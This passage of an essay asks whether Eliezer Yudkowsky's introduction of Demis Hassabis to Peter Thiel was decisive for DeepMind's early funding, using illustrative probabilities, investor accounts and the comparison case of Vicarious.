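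Missing Thiel altogether would have been more serious. Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026), a blog post by an angel investor, describes Hassabis pitching to "countless investors" and nearly all of them refusing. The writer admits he could easily have refused too, since DeepMind had no product or revenue. But "countless" could mean almost any number. If a hundred investors had refused, DeepMind might have had no hope besides Thiel, but if only four had, Hassabis had barely started looking.

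In a passage that Ferriss read aloud, Mallaby wrote that the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor before Thiel was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw AGI as a search for "God's algorithm". Gammon might never have invested, but his interest suggests that Thiel was not the only person with unusual enough motives to consider DeepMind.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the founders had a 70 per cent chance of meeting Thiel without Yudkowsky and getting the same investment. Suppose also that, if they hadn't, they had a 40 per cent chance of finding another investor within two years. The chance of DeepMind still having no money after two years would then be 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent. That is well short of the usual story, in which Yudkowsky made DeepMind possible, but it would still be a lot of influence for one conversation.

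A delay might have been more likely than complete failure. According to the LessWrong review, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was such a contrarian bet, but by late 2012 he had stopped investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If AI seemed mainstream to him by then, Hassabis could probably have found another investor, though he might no longer have been looking. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis would have been happy to build AGI at a university if that had been possible, so without early money he might have continued with neuroscience.

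The answer also depends on which of Yudkowsky's contributions we imagine removing. DeepMind would probably have got its money without his few words at a party. But without his previous ten years of work, there might have been no Singularity Institute and no summit for Hassabis and Legg to speak at, and Thiel might have had less reason to think about AGI. Altman's vague wording describes this broader help better than the specific story about an introduction does. The broader help is harder to measure, because other people also built the institute and the summit, and Thiel might have come to AGI through somebody else's writing.

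Comparison cases would narrow the range, and the most useful is Vicarious, a Californian company that also wanted to build AI with human-like general intelligence. It launched within months of DeepMind, with money from investors including Founders Fund, Dustin Moskovitz and Adam D'Angelo. So Founders Fund was willing to back more than one company of this kind, and other rich people would invest alongside it. If the founders of Vicarious reached Founders Fund without help from Yudkowsky's circle, his introduction looks less necessary for DeepMind. But the comparison is imperfect, because Vicarious didn't ask anyone to invest in London.

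A historian could also look for other people Yudkowsky introduced to Thiel. If Thiel backed most of them, a recommendation from Yudkowsky probably influenced him, but if he backed only Hassabis and Legg, they probably won the money mainly through their own efforts. The other speakers at the 2010 summit would be a useful comparison too, since some of them met Thiel at the same party and may have had projects that needed funding. The investors who refused DeepMind may still have their notes from 2010, which would show how many refused and whether any nearly invested.
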